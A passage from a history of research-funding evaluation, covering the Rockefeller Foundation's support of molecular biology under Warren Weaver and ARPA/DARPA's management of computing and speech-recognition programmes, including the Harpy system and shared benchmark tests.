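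By "improper" he seems to have meant that a foundation should not claim other people's discoveries. His account of DNA shows why he worried. He gave much of the credit to Watson and Crick, but also credited the X-ray work of Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin at King's College London, the structural ideas of Pauling and Astbury, and years of chemistry by others. The Foundation had supported Pauling, Astbury and the King's laboratory. Philanthropy Roundtable adds that Rockefeller grants paid for many of the assistants in Watson and Crick's laboratory, and for X-ray equipment there that it calls central to the mapping of DNA. However, the decisive X-ray data came from London. A funder that paid for part of the work in so many places cannot sensibly calculate its share of the result.

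His argument is weaker as a claim about what anyone could learn. A single patient has no control either, but doctors learn whether a drug works by comparing groups of patients, as British researchers had done with random allocation in a 1948 trial of streptomycin. Weaver understood this kind of reasoning well. He had published on probability and statistics, and in the same essay he explained that an insurance company cannot know when one person will die but can predict how many people will. The Foundation could likewise have compared its 1,400 fellows with applicants who had only just missed a fellowship.

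He would probably have learned little about discoveries from the comparison, because discoveries are too rare to measure in a group of 1,400 and most would have come after the officers had retired. Comparing something more common, such as whether fellows were still doing research ten years later, would have been more likely to give a useful result.

Weaver was more willing to publish numbers for work the Foundation ran itself. The 1958 report says that Mexico had once imported more than 300,000 tons of wheat a year and would soon need no imports, and that farmers had planted new disease-resistant varieties on more than 95 per cent of the country's wheat land. More than 450 Mexicans had trained with the programme. These are better early signals than any he had for biology, since a farmer who plants a new seed risks his own harvest on it. But there is no control to compare them with, and the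 report acknowledges that the Mexican government was expanding irrigation and the supply of fertilizer at the same time.

He was also wary of judging grants by prizes. If titles were the test of a grant, he wrote, the *World Almanac* and a bright secretarial staff could replace foundation officers. He took pride only in having supported people long before the honors came. His example was a biochemist who won a Nobel Prize 22 years after his first Rockefeller grant and had the Foundation's support for almost all of that time.

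Twelve years later, Weaver was less modest. In his 1970 autobiography he called the Foundation's support vital in accelerating "and even in initiating" molecular biology. Rees writes that Weaver looked for an objective basis for this view and found it in a count of Nobel Prizes.

### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

In the late 1960s the geneticist George Beadle, whose bread-mold research the Rockefeller Foundation had supported, identified 18 people who had won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 and had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Foundation. Weaver passed on Beadle's count and added that the help had come, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. Admirers of the programme still quote the count, and they often credit it to Weaver.

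Beadle won his own prize in 1958, so he was very likely one of the fifteen. That does not make the count wrong, but "some aspect of molecular biology" is a loose category, and a grateful grantee decided who belonged in it. Weaver had coined the term "molecular biology" to describe the research he was funding.

What Beadle measured was the share of winners who had Rockefeller support, which was 83 per cent. A patron deciding whether to copy Weaver needs to know how much likelier the supported scientists were to win than similar scientists without support. To work that out, one also has to know how common Rockefeller support was. If a share *p* of all comparable scientists had it, then a supported scientist was

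*R* = (15 / *p*) ÷ (3 / (1 − *p*)) = 5(1 − *p*) / *p*

times as likely to win as an unsupported one.

| Share of comparable scientists with Rockefeller support | How many times likelier a supported scientist was to win |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 15 |
| One half | 5 |
| Three quarters | 1.7 |
| Five sixths | 1 |

The same fifteen out of eighteen could therefore mean that the officers had done extremely well or no better than chance. The true share is unknown but may well have been high, because the Foundation was among the largest patrons of academic science before the war and sought out laboratories that were bringing physics and chemistry into biology. "Support" could also mean very little money, since Kohler records that the smallest grants to individuals ran from $100 to $1,000. Even a ratio of 5 would not separate the officers' skill in picking people from any effect the money had.

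The count of laureates also does not measure how many grantees succeeded. If all fifteen laureates had been among the 1,400 fellows, about one fellow in 93 would have won a prize. That is only a rough guide, because some of the winners held grants rather than fellowships and many of the fellows worked in agriculture. It is still a remarkable rate for any group of scientists, but it leaves out the other 99 per cent of the fellows, and a funder building a field depends on them too.

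The average gap of nineteen years between first support and prize is close to what random timing would produce. Weaver's main programme of grants to American biologists ran from about 1932 to 1951. If the winners had first received money at random dates in that period, and their prizes at random dates between 1954 and 1965, the average gap would have been 18 years. The nineteen-year figure is evidence that the officers were not merely funding people who were already famous, but not that they had unusual foresight. It also depends on what counts as the first support. Beadle won his prize 27 years after his National Research Council fellowship, which a committee awarded with Rockefeller money, but 21 years after he moved to Stanford, where the Foundation's officers supported his work.

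The best evidence that the money mattered is a 1967 letter to Weaver from Max Delbrück, a German physicist who turned to biology and won a Nobel Prize in 1969. Delbrück, who is not included in the count, wrote that without the Foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s, "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology." Rees warns that such comments are hard to assess, and a grantee is unlikely to tell his old patron that the money made no difference. But Delbrück named the years in which he needed help, and few other patrons in 1937 were paying physicists to become biologists. His letter describes only one career, though, and another laureate might have told Weaver that he would have managed without the money.

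Later admirers have repeated the method on a larger scale. *Philanthropy* magazine searched the records in 2013 and found 47 Nobel laureates in medicine, biochemistry and health who had received significant Rockefeller support before their prizes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. A longer list of winners still has the same defect if nobody lists the people who were not supported.

### The historians' dispute

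Philanthropy Roundtable also credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly" establishing the new science. The historian Pnina Abir-Am had challenged that kind of claim in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*. She argued that earlier accounts overstated the Foundation's part in the rise of molecular biology, and that its policy was misdirected. In her view, Weaver's officers mainly paid to move techniques from the physical sciences into biology, which gave physicists and chemists power over biological research and made biologists the junior partners.

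Writings by Weaver and by Kohler, a historian sympathetic to him, support parts of this. Kohler found nothing new in Weaver's idea of using physics and chemistry to reform biology. Geneticists in Morgan's school were already predicting that chemistry would explain the gene, embryologists were looking for the chemicals that organise an embryo, and physicists such as Niels Bohr were speculating about biology. Some of the change would surely have come without Rockefeller money. Weaver admitted in 1958 that his training had almost certainly made him too enthusiastic about biology that can be measured precisely. He found it hard to get very excited about systematics, the classification of living things.

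The journal printed four replies in 1984, with an answer from Abir-Am. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer had been central to the programme. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed, and John Fuerst addressed the definition of molecular biology.

How much credit Rockefeller deserves depends a good deal on how molecular biology is defined. If it means finding the shapes of large molecules, Rockefeller grants supported work throughout its early history, from Svedberg's ultracentrifuge to Pauling's proteins. If it means finding out how genes store and copy information, Rockefeller's role is more mixed. Beadle and Delbrück had Rockefeller support, but Avery's group worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which had its own endowment and did not depend on Weaver's programme.

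In at least two projects, the physical scientists could not simply take over from the biologists, contrary to the claim that physicists dominated. In the Netherlands, the Foundation supported the physicist Leonard Ornstein, of Utrecht, and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, of Delft, who studied living cells with precise measurements of light. Wilbur Tisdale, the officer who followed the project, wrote to Weaver in 1935 that the biologists had at first been very much lost in Ornstein's laboratory and the physicists almost as lost in the biology, but that they now got on very well. Kluyver told him that he had thought he knew something about accurate experiments until he saw how often Ornstein checked his light sources. At the University of Chicago, where a physical chemist led a similar project, the work suffered whenever he had no biologist to work with. These examples don't answer the larger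 criticism that the money could have done more good elsewhere.

Kohler was more interested in the job Weaver had created than in who deserved credit for molecular biology. He called Weaver a "manager of science", someone who chose which problems deserved attention across several disciplines, looked for people to work on them, and left the experiments to the scientists. Kohler thought Weaver had changed biochemistry in particular. Few of Weaver's grantees in biochemistry and biophysics were biochemists in the usual sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. This is evidence against the idea that the Foundation merely paid for what would have happened anyway, because the established leaders would presumably have spent the money differently.

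In a later article, which Rees quotes, Kohler wrote that the Rockefeller programmes had helped to shape how federal science agencies worked after the war. If so, the arrival of public money is better evidence of the Foundation's influence on how governments pay for science than of its influence on biology. Even that influence was limited, because the agencies' officials never had as much discretion as Weaver. Kohler's 1991 book, *Partners in Science*, examined the relations between patrons and scientists and deliberately gave little space to laboratory work, so it does not settle how much the money achieved there.

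The programme was also hard to judge because it became famous for something it had not promised. When Weaver presented it to the trustees in February 1934, he asked whether science could learn to breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control, cure disorders of the glands and make human behavior rational. The programme delivered little of this. By 1938 it had narrowed to chemistry and genetics, and Kohler partly credits the Depression for this focus. Tight budgets had forced Weaver to drop subjects that would probably have distracted him, including colloid chemistry, the study of fine particles suspended in liquids. A reviewer who held him to his 1934 promises would have rated the programme lower just as it was improving.

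### Work the officers turned down or dropped

Historians tend to hear about a refusal only when the applicant later became well known, so the surviving cases cannot show how often the officers were wrong. They do show what the Foundation passed over when it chose molecular biology. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who briefly ran the natural sciences division before Weaver, proposed in 1930 to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, including photosynthesis. He resigned in 1931, and the Foundation dropped his plan. Kohler concludes that the Foundation's choice of field depended largely on who happened to hold the post. In 1941 the Foundation sent a team to study Mexican farming, and agriculture eventually received almost a third of the money Weaver oversaw.

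In the mid-1930s the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham and several colleagues hoped that the Foundation would pay for an institute to study how chemistry and physics give living things their form. His circle included the embryologist Conrad Waddington and J. D. Bernal, who in 1934 had helped take the first good X-ray photographs of a protein crystal. The proposal combined physics, chemistry and biology much as Weaver's plan did, but the Foundation did not fund it. This was not clearly a mistake, because the embryologists' search for a single organising chemical soon ran into trouble, and Weaver judged that embryology would not be ready for X-ray methods for some time.

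Biophysics is the more telling case. In 1938 Weaver declined to pay for the university posts and laboratories the subject needed, though he recommended it to a new foundation that might have the faith and patience to support it. After the war Britain's Medical Research Council, a government body, set up a biophysics unit at King's College London under the physicist John Randall, and the Rockefeller Foundation also gave his group a grant. Wilkins and Franklin took their X-ray pictures of DNA there.

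## ARPA from open-ended funding to set exams, 1958 to 1976

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on machine intelligence. Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison had doubts, and Morison pressed McCarthy to invite a wider range of people. The Foundation eventually granted $7,500, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing. The 1956 meeting gave artificial intelligence its name. Within ten years the US Department of Defense was spending about a hundred times the Foundation's grant each year on artificial intelligence at one university.

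The Eisenhower administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its first jobs were space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. ARPA ran no laboratories. It hired technical experts as programme managers, who paid universities and companies to do the research. In 1972 it became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), though many researchers kept using the old name.

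Weaver ran his Rockefeller division for 27 years and could wait to see how a fellow turned out. ARPA's managers have usually stayed for three to five years, so they seldom see more than early signals from anything they start. They also spend far more than Rockefeller officers did. A typical Rockefeller project grant was $6,700 a year, while ARPA paid $2.3 million a year for Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That was more than Weaver's whole division spent in a typical year of the 1930s, though prices had more than doubled by then.

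DARPA managers can also stop work already under way, whereas a Rockefeller officer normally let a three-year grant run out. *Lessons from DARPA's Experience* (Van Atta, Windham and Bonvillian, 2019) describes projects of three to five years that a manager can extend, redirect or end, with only two layers of management above to convince. Practice has varied more than this suggests. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) covers nine programmes, and several interviewees thought their own programme was untypical.

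### Materials and computing

In 1960 ARPA began funding Interdisciplinary Laboratories for materials research at Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and within a few years it supported twelve. Rockets, reactors and electronics all needed materials nobody yet knew how to make, and the researchers who might work out how were in separate departments of metallurgy, chemistry and physics. The contracts ran for several years and paid for shared instruments, professors and graduate students, and each university chose its own research. The contracts resembled the building grants that the Rockefeller boards had made in the 1920s, except that ARPA had picked the subject.

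ARPA could easily measure the laboratories' growth by counting doctorates and the departments that shared an instrument. It was harder to tell what its money had caused. Northwestern had a materials science department before it had an ARPA contract, and the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA paid for similar laboratories elsewhere. Van Atta and colleagues list materials science among the fields ARPA helped create. This is plausible, because physicists and metallurgists had little reason to share a laboratory until somebody paid for one, but the claim describes the field's growth without comparing it to what would have happened without ARPA.

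In computing, ARPA was closer to being the only funder. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at MIT and at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), opened ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. He and his successors concentrated the money on a few places, chiefly MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford, with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) joining them in 1966. They described their aims broadly. Project MAC, which was meant to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its budget on artificial intelligence, with what the National Research Council calls "few specific objectives". Allen Newell of Carnegie recalled that the office built up computer science there "in whatever fashion we thought best".

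The managers judged the work mostly as fellow researchers would. They knew the field, visited the laboratories, and could try what a group had built at a terminal. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, also brought the heads of the funded groups together every year to explain and debate their work. The managers also looked at a group's students and at how widely its tools spread. McCarthy's LISP, for example, soon became the usual programming language for artificial intelligence.

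Expert visitors can notice things that no published paper records, as Weaver's officers did. But a manager who funds his former colleagues may also share their blind spots, and Licklider funded both of his old employers. The selection effect was also large, because MIT and Carnegie already led the subject when ARPA arrived. They had reached that position with small sums from the Air Force, the Navy and a military-funded laboratory.

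There is still a good case that ARPA's money made the field larger. IBM, which had lent staff to the 1956 meeting, looked likely to be AI's other big patron, but an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support. From the 1960s to the 1990s, ARPA supplied most of the US funding for AI. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like this funding had been "in our wildest imaginings". He was a grateful grantee, like the laureates who wrote to Weaver, but he also knew firsthand what Carnegie could afford before 1962.

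### Military relevance and Heilmeier's questions

Open-ended funding became harder to defend during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to bar the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". He wanted civilian agencies to support basic science instead. Congress softened the wording a year later, but by then managers expected to be asked how their research served the military. In 1972 ARPA transferred its materials laboratories to the National Science Foundation.

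ARPA kept funding artificial intelligence because its managers could claim a military use for it. Licklider had argued as early as 1964 that it was the key to better systems for commanding forces. Such claims are easy to make and don't help a funder tell good research from bad, but they did change what researchers had to write. In December 1970 Minsky and Papert (1970) arranged their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* largely by research topic, including a programming language, computer vision, and why the laboratory studied knowledge instead of theorem-proving. Three years later the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the military, published *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (Turn, 1974), part of a study that ARPA had commissioned to find military uses for speech research it was already funding.

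George Heilmeier, an engineer who had helped invent the liquid crystal display, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He expected anyone proposing a programme to answer eight questions, and the agency still uses them.

| Question, in short | What an applicant has to state |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | A goal that an outsider could tell had been reached or missed |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | The best existing result, which becomes the baseline |
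| What is new, and why should it work? | A reason to expect success where others have stopped |
| Who cares? | A user, and the difference that success would make to that user |
| What are the risks? | The likeliest causes of failure, before any of them occurs |
| How much will it cost? | A sum to set against the benefit |
| How long will it take? | A date after which the patron can call the work late |
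| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | The tests, and what would count as passing |

A persuasive applicant can deal with most of these on the day of the decision. The exams matter later, because they give the manager an agreed reason to stop a project halfway and give the researchers some protection if he changes his mind.

Heilmeier was buying new military capabilities, and his list of questions worked well for that. But he did not ask about students, tools or university posts, which are most of what field-builders fund. He also did not ask who would do the work if DARPA refused, a question Rockefeller officers had routinely asked. In 1962 Licklider could have answered "Who cares?" at length, but he could hardly have written a final exam for computer science.

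The stealth aircraft was one of them. In 1974 DARPA asked aircraft companies how to make a plane that radar could barely detect. It wanted a reduction of ten times or more, but most companies offered slight improvements. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Heilmeier and his staff decided that only a full-scale plane in flight would convince anyone, but he refused to go ahead without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force doubted that the plane would be worth having, but agreed once the Pentagon's head of research promised that the money would not come out of its existing programmes. Lockheed built the prototype between 1976 and 1978, and it led to the F-117A. The Air Force's backing had answered "Who cares?", and engineers could measure how much radar the plane reflected. It is much harder to establish who would want a computer that understands speech, and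 to measure how well it works.

### An exam for machines that listen

ARPA had set an exam for speech research four years before Heilmeier arrived. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the committee that advised against more machine translation, published a letter saying that speech recognition was "attractive to money" and that most people who built recognizers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". After that, anyone who wanted public money for speech research had to say in advance what would count as success.

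Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the computing office, asked a group of specialists whether they could build a system within three years that understood 10,000 words from any speaker over a telephone. Newell chaired the group, which included Licklider, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon and William Woods of BBN. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Woods said at a meeting in November 1975 that they had told Roberts they could not do it at all, but would have a good chance with five years and more modest goals. In their written report of May 1971, they called the chance "moderate".

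Researchers therefore set most of the targets, and some of them later competed. The group included Reddy, Woods and members from two other future contractors. They knew better than anyone at ARPA what was possible, but they also had an interest in setting a test they could pass. The Speech Understanding Research programme that followed ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost roughly $3 million a year.

The group measured success by "semantic error", so a system could get a word wrong and still pass if it understood the request well enough to do the right thing. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* gives the targets in detail and describes how Carnegie Mellon's system Harpy performed five years later.

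| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar | 1,011 words, for retrieving documents |
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women |
| Sound | Good microphone, quiet room | Close-talking microphone, computer terminal room |
| Semantic error | Under 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Speed | A few times real time, on a computer running 100 million instructions a second | 80 times real time, on a computer running 0.35 million instructions a second |

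In early experiments, people who tried to identify speech sounds from a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, were wrong about a quarter of the time, even when they could give several possible sounds. When they could also search the vocabulary for possible words and use their sense of what the sentence meant, they got 96 per cent of the words right. Most of the teams concluded from this that a machine would need explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning to make up for what the sounds left out.

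They built that knowledge into very different systems. BBN's system answered questions about travel budgets. SRI worked with the System Development Corporation (SDC), a software company, on one that answered questions about American, Soviet and British ships. SRI was aiming at ordinary conversation, so its part could work out what "it" meant or use the previous question to complete a fragment such as "The Ethan Allen?" BBN sent ARPA technical progress reports every three months, including *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976). ARPA could also watch the teams demonstrate partial systems.

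Carnegie Mellon built one system after another and threw most of them away. Reddy estimated in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 choices each, giving between a million and a hundred million possible designs. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in June 1972, got 69 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker finished in April 1974, got 51 per cent wrong but ran five to ten times slower.

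Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student, then worked out which features had made these two systems succeed and combined them in Harpy. Harpy stored every sentence that its grammar allowed as paths through one large network. As it processed speech, it kept only the paths that were nearly as good as the best one so far, a technique called beam search, so it never had to backtrack. For three years the group had put most of its effort into another system, Hearsay-II, in which separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard". ARPA had set a goal but left the method open, which allowed a student's side project to win.

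### Whether Harpy passed

On paper, Harpy passed in September 1976. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in artificial intelligence of a five-year prediction coming true "on time and within budget". The speed target, for instance, allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Harpy needed 80 seconds of computing per second of speech on a machine that ran 0.35 million instructions a second:

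80 × 0.35 = 28 million instructions per second of speech,

which is less than a tenth of the limit. But a person who spoke for three seconds waited four minutes for an answer. The rule made sense in 1971, because the group expected faster computers, and it meant that Harpy could pass a test of speed while being far too slow to use.

There was a better objection about the grammar. The group had fixed the size of the vocabulary but had only said that the grammar could be highly artificial, so each team chose its own. How hard a sentence is to recognize depends less on the size of the dictionary than on how many words could come next. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had sat on the study group, reviewed the results in 1977. On average, about 33 words could follow any given word in Harpy's grammar, against about 105 in SDC's and nearly 200 in BBN's. For a six-word sentence, that is roughly

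33⁶ ≈ 1.3 billion possibilities for Harpy, and 195⁶ ≈ 55 trillion for BBN,

or about 43,000 times as many. BBN's system understood 44 per cent of its sentences and SDC's 24 per cent, against Harpy's 95, but the numbers don't measure the same thing. In 1983 IBM researchers proposed a measure of difficulty based on this idea, called perplexity, and dismissed vocabulary size as "practically useless" by comparison.

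The study group had foreseen part of the problem and asked for public data, so that people could compare how different systems handled the same speech. But the teams had different tasks, grammars and recordings, so KubeDojo is too generous in concluding that this part of the plan worked. The programme was not a common task evaluation, in which all teams work on the same data and a third party scores them in the same way. The only fair comparison was between the two Carnegie Mellon systems, which could use the same grammar, and even that is uncertain because the reported results for one of them, Hearsay-II, differ. Reddy reported 16 per cent semantic error for Hearsay-II, while the programme's steering committee credited it with understanding 91 per cent of sentences, which would have been just inside the limit.

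Luck also affected the scores. Walker records in *Research on Speech Understanding and Related Areas at SRI* that SDC lost its computer facility during the work on the joint system. A manager who followed the project closely would have known this and allowed for it, but the final score could not reflect the loss.

Klatt also pointed out that the targets did not require a useful task, a low cost, or a grammar that a person could speak without constantly straying outside it. Harpy cost about $5 a sentence, by Carnegie Mellon's own estimate. Each speaker first had to read 20 to 30 sentences to tune it, a requirement that some accounts call slight and others substantial. Harpy met the specification but was still far from a system the armed forces would buy.

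### Why no follow-on came

ARPA did not pay for a second round. It had mostly decided this before Harpy was ready in August 1976, though Harpy's critics could take the decision as a verdict on the result. Major Carlstrom, the Air Force officer who managed the programme, told the November 1975 workshop that the programme would end within a year and that funding had reached "a very strained point". He said ARPA wanted the technology to keep advancing but would probably find it hard to pay as much as before.

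Carlstrom had invited the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, partly to learn what they planned to spend. Some of these agencies were working on machines that recognized a small number of separate words, which were more immediately useful than a system that took minutes to process one sentence. Weaver had withdrawn from biology after larger funders arrived, whereas ARPA left speech research with no larger funder in place. ARPA did not build up another large speech programme until the mid-1980s.

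The researchers therefore passed their exam, at least by the agreed rules, but lost their funding anyway. An exam can protect a research group only if the funder has the money and the intention to act on a pass. In 1971 nobody had written down what ARPA would do if a system met the targets.

### The method that won

Researchers at IBM, working without ARPA's money, were meanwhile treating speech recognition as a problem in statistics. Their recognizer took a recording *X* and looked for the sentence *W* with the largest value of

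*P*(*X* | *W*) × *P*(*W*),

where *P*(*W*) is how likely anyone is to say that sentence, and *P*(*X* | *W*) is how likely that sentence is to produce those sounds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sound fits "chips" with probability 0.6 and "ships" with probability 0.4, and that the user of a naval database says "ships" half the time and "chips" one time in a hundred. The scores are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "ships" and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for "chips", so the machine chooses "ships". It needs no rule about navies, only counts from past speech.

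To calculate such probabilities, the IBM group used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of steps between states that the listener cannot observe. The probability of each step depends only on the current state, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different sounds. A computer can estimate all these probabilities from recordings. Hidden Markov models dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until about 2010, when neural networks began to replace parts of them.

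ARPA had paid for this method too. Baker's Dragon was a hidden Markov model, and in 1974 it was already more accurate than Hearsay-I. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Dragon examined every path through its network, so a larger network needed more computing, and Reddy's group had to handle a vocabulary of a thousand words by 1976. Reddy reported afterwards that the later systems did not use the Markov model, though he thought Dragon's other ideas had been very valuable. Baker worked on speech at IBM and later founded the company that made the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking.

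In 1974, a programme manager could not easily have known that Dragon would matter most. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that many experts distrusted it. Linguists knew that no natural language works like a Markov process, and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that so simple a model could replace knowledge of grammar and meaning. The method also needed far more recorded speech and computing power than anyone had in 1976, so a more patient ARPA might still have waited a decade for useful results. But a manager could have seen that a general method with little built-in expertise had beaten a carefully designed one, and that its weakness was speed, which computers were steadily improving. The targets gave him no reason to act on either observation.

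The exam did reward one lasting idea, beam search, which Harpy's designers used to make their system fast enough. Huang and colleagues report that it remained the most widely used way of searching for the right words for decades. Hearsay-II lost, but its blackboard influenced the design of other artificial intelligence systems. Walker argued soon after the programme ended that its advances in handling sounds, grammar and meaning mattered more for the future than the demonstration did. He may have been biased, since he was at SRI, which had not won, but two of the programme's most durable results, Dragon and the blackboard, did come from systems other than the winner.

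### Managing instead of evaluating

Van Atta and colleagues think DARPA was right to rely on what they call continuous management. The agency does not assess its research programmes afterward. They argue that its managers, as experts, can quickly judge whether a project is succeeding, change it when something unexpected happens and end it if it still fails. Their example of what happens without continuous management is Project AGILE, ARPA's research for the war against insurgents in Vietnam. It lasted about a decade, without clear limits or much discipline, and they call it "an ignominious failure". They acknowledge that AGILE may have failed because it looked for technical answers to a political problem, in which case better management would have ended it sooner but not made it succeed.

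The speech programme gives this argument some support. Long before the final test, ARPA could see from quarterly reports and demonstrations which teams were making progress, and Reddy's group learned more from its discarded systems than it would have from a single design. Roberts also got a useful answer in 1971 by letting experts reject his first request. A funder that sets an exam still needs this kind of judgment, because somebody has to notice when the exam has become a poor guide to the goal.

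But continuous management depends on the manager staying. Roberts left ARPA in 1973, two years into a five-year programme, and other people had to decide how to judge Harpy. A manager on a short term also has little reason to ask ten years later what became of Dragon, and without later evaluation nobody else at the agency had that job either. Cheney and Van Atta admit that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that this may have biased their own choice of cases. A retrospective study would have to start with a full list of programmes, including those nobody wrote about.

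Exams also have a drawback that good management may not remove. Once a team's funding depends on a test, the researchers work on whatever the test measures. ARPA scored systems on the sentences they understood under fixed conditions, so Carnegie Mellon made the grammar small and the network fast. SRI spent its effort on conversation, which was closer to what Licklider had originally wanted from computers, and earned no credit for it. This makes exams safest for an established problem with an agreed measure, such as how much radar a plane reflects. In a new field, people often don't yet know what to measure, and finding that out may be the most useful result of early funding. ARPA spent five years and about $15 million on speech before IBM's researchers published a good measure of how hard the task was.

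## Shared tests, prize races and DARPA's transition records, 1984 to 2015

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it had to satisfy officials who knew John Pierce's criticisms. Pierce, who criticized the evidence as much as the machines, had helped cut off funding for machine translation after 1966 and for speech recognition after 1969.

The agencies paying for machine translation, including the Defense Department, had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in 1964. Pierce chaired the resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It found that the government had plenty of human translators and that machine translations needed too much correction to save time or money. One member had readers rate human and machine translations of the same Russian passages, and the human translations scored higher. The experiment showed how far machine translation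 lagged behind human translation, but ALPAC ran it only once, so it couldn't show whether the gap was narrowing. The committee wanted some research to continue, with agencies spending their money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals".

Pierce was blunter in his 1969 letter on speech. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". The same criticism partly applied to ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, because nobody could fairly compare its teams' scores.

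DARPA responded with the common task evaluation, which used shared data and an outside scorer. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has worked on DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s, credits the method to Charles Wayne, a defense and intelligence official who became a programme manager at the agency. Liberman thinks no other kind of speech programme could have won American funding at the time. The dates suggest that Wayne did more to establish the method than to invent it. A biographical note in AI Magazine (2020) puts his first term at DARPA from 1988 to 1992, but the first shared test was in March 1987, and officials had been drafting plans for one since 1985.

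### How the shared test worked

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett 1987) set out the rules for the first round. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The task was to recognize sentences about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN, one of the contractors, wrote 2,200 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. BBN and Carnegie Mellon received some of the recordings early to develop their systems, but received the test recordings only in the last week of February. One set of 100 test sentences came from ten people whose voices were new to the systems, and another 100 came from four people whose voices the systems had trained on.

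NIST soon made the word error rate its main measure of progress. A scorer lines up the machine's words with what the person said and counts the words it got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If someone says "show all ships in the Bering Strait" and a machine transcribes this as "show all chips in Bering Strait now", it has got one word wrong, dropped one and added one. That is three errors in seven words, an error rate of 43 per cent. The measure ignores meaning, so dropping "the" counts as much as turning ships into chips. But two people who apply the rules will get the same number, which they might not if they had to judge whether the machine had understood. The rules even specified that San Diego counted as one word and Bering Strait as two.

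The teams could still choose their own grammars, but they also had to process the same sentences without one, so that any of the 1,000 words could come next. That gave DARPA one result it could compare directly across teams.

The first round was not yet neutral. Each team scored itself with its own software, and both had BBN's full list of sentences, including the ones in the test. Some of their grammars matched that list, and Pallett required the teams to disclose how they had used it. He also conceded that the rules let teams rerun the test sentences with different settings so many times that the sentences would be of limited use afterward. For the next round, in October 1987, his bureau chose fresh recordings and supplied standard scoring software.

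After that, the teams met a new test every six to nine months, according to Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*. After each round they explained their methods to one another, and everyone quickly adopted whatever had worked. A team could change one part of its system, rerun the same sentences and learn what that part contributed. Makhoul and Schwartz report that modelling each speech sound together with its neighbors cut errors by about half, and that tracking how the sound was changing halved them again. Better estimates of probabilities and attention to the joins between words each removed about another fifth. If these gains were independent, together they would leave

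0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16

of the original errors, about a sixfold improvement. The measured improvement in DARPA's programme was fivefold in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz both worked for BBN, but this is easier to believe than most claims by grantees, because a rival could check it on the same recordings.

Researchers disliked the system at first. Liberman quotes one complaint, "It's like being in first grade again", but adds that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) described the method as a safeguard against fraud that turned out to speed up communication and make it easier for newcomers to join. The statistician David Donoho has called it the "secret sauce" of machine learning, since a group can improve its score by trial and error without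 a theory of why a change helps. That might have only partly satisfied Pierce, who wanted clear knowledge as well as better machines.

The neutral scorer also protected the programme manager from being misled by polite grantees. Jackel, who ran robotics programmes at DARPA, warns in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019) that new managers suddenly acquire many friends and that "people never contradict you". He thinks this can give them a false impression of their own ability. Weaver's officers, who relied on visits and conversation, must have faced the same problem.

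### What falling error rates were worth

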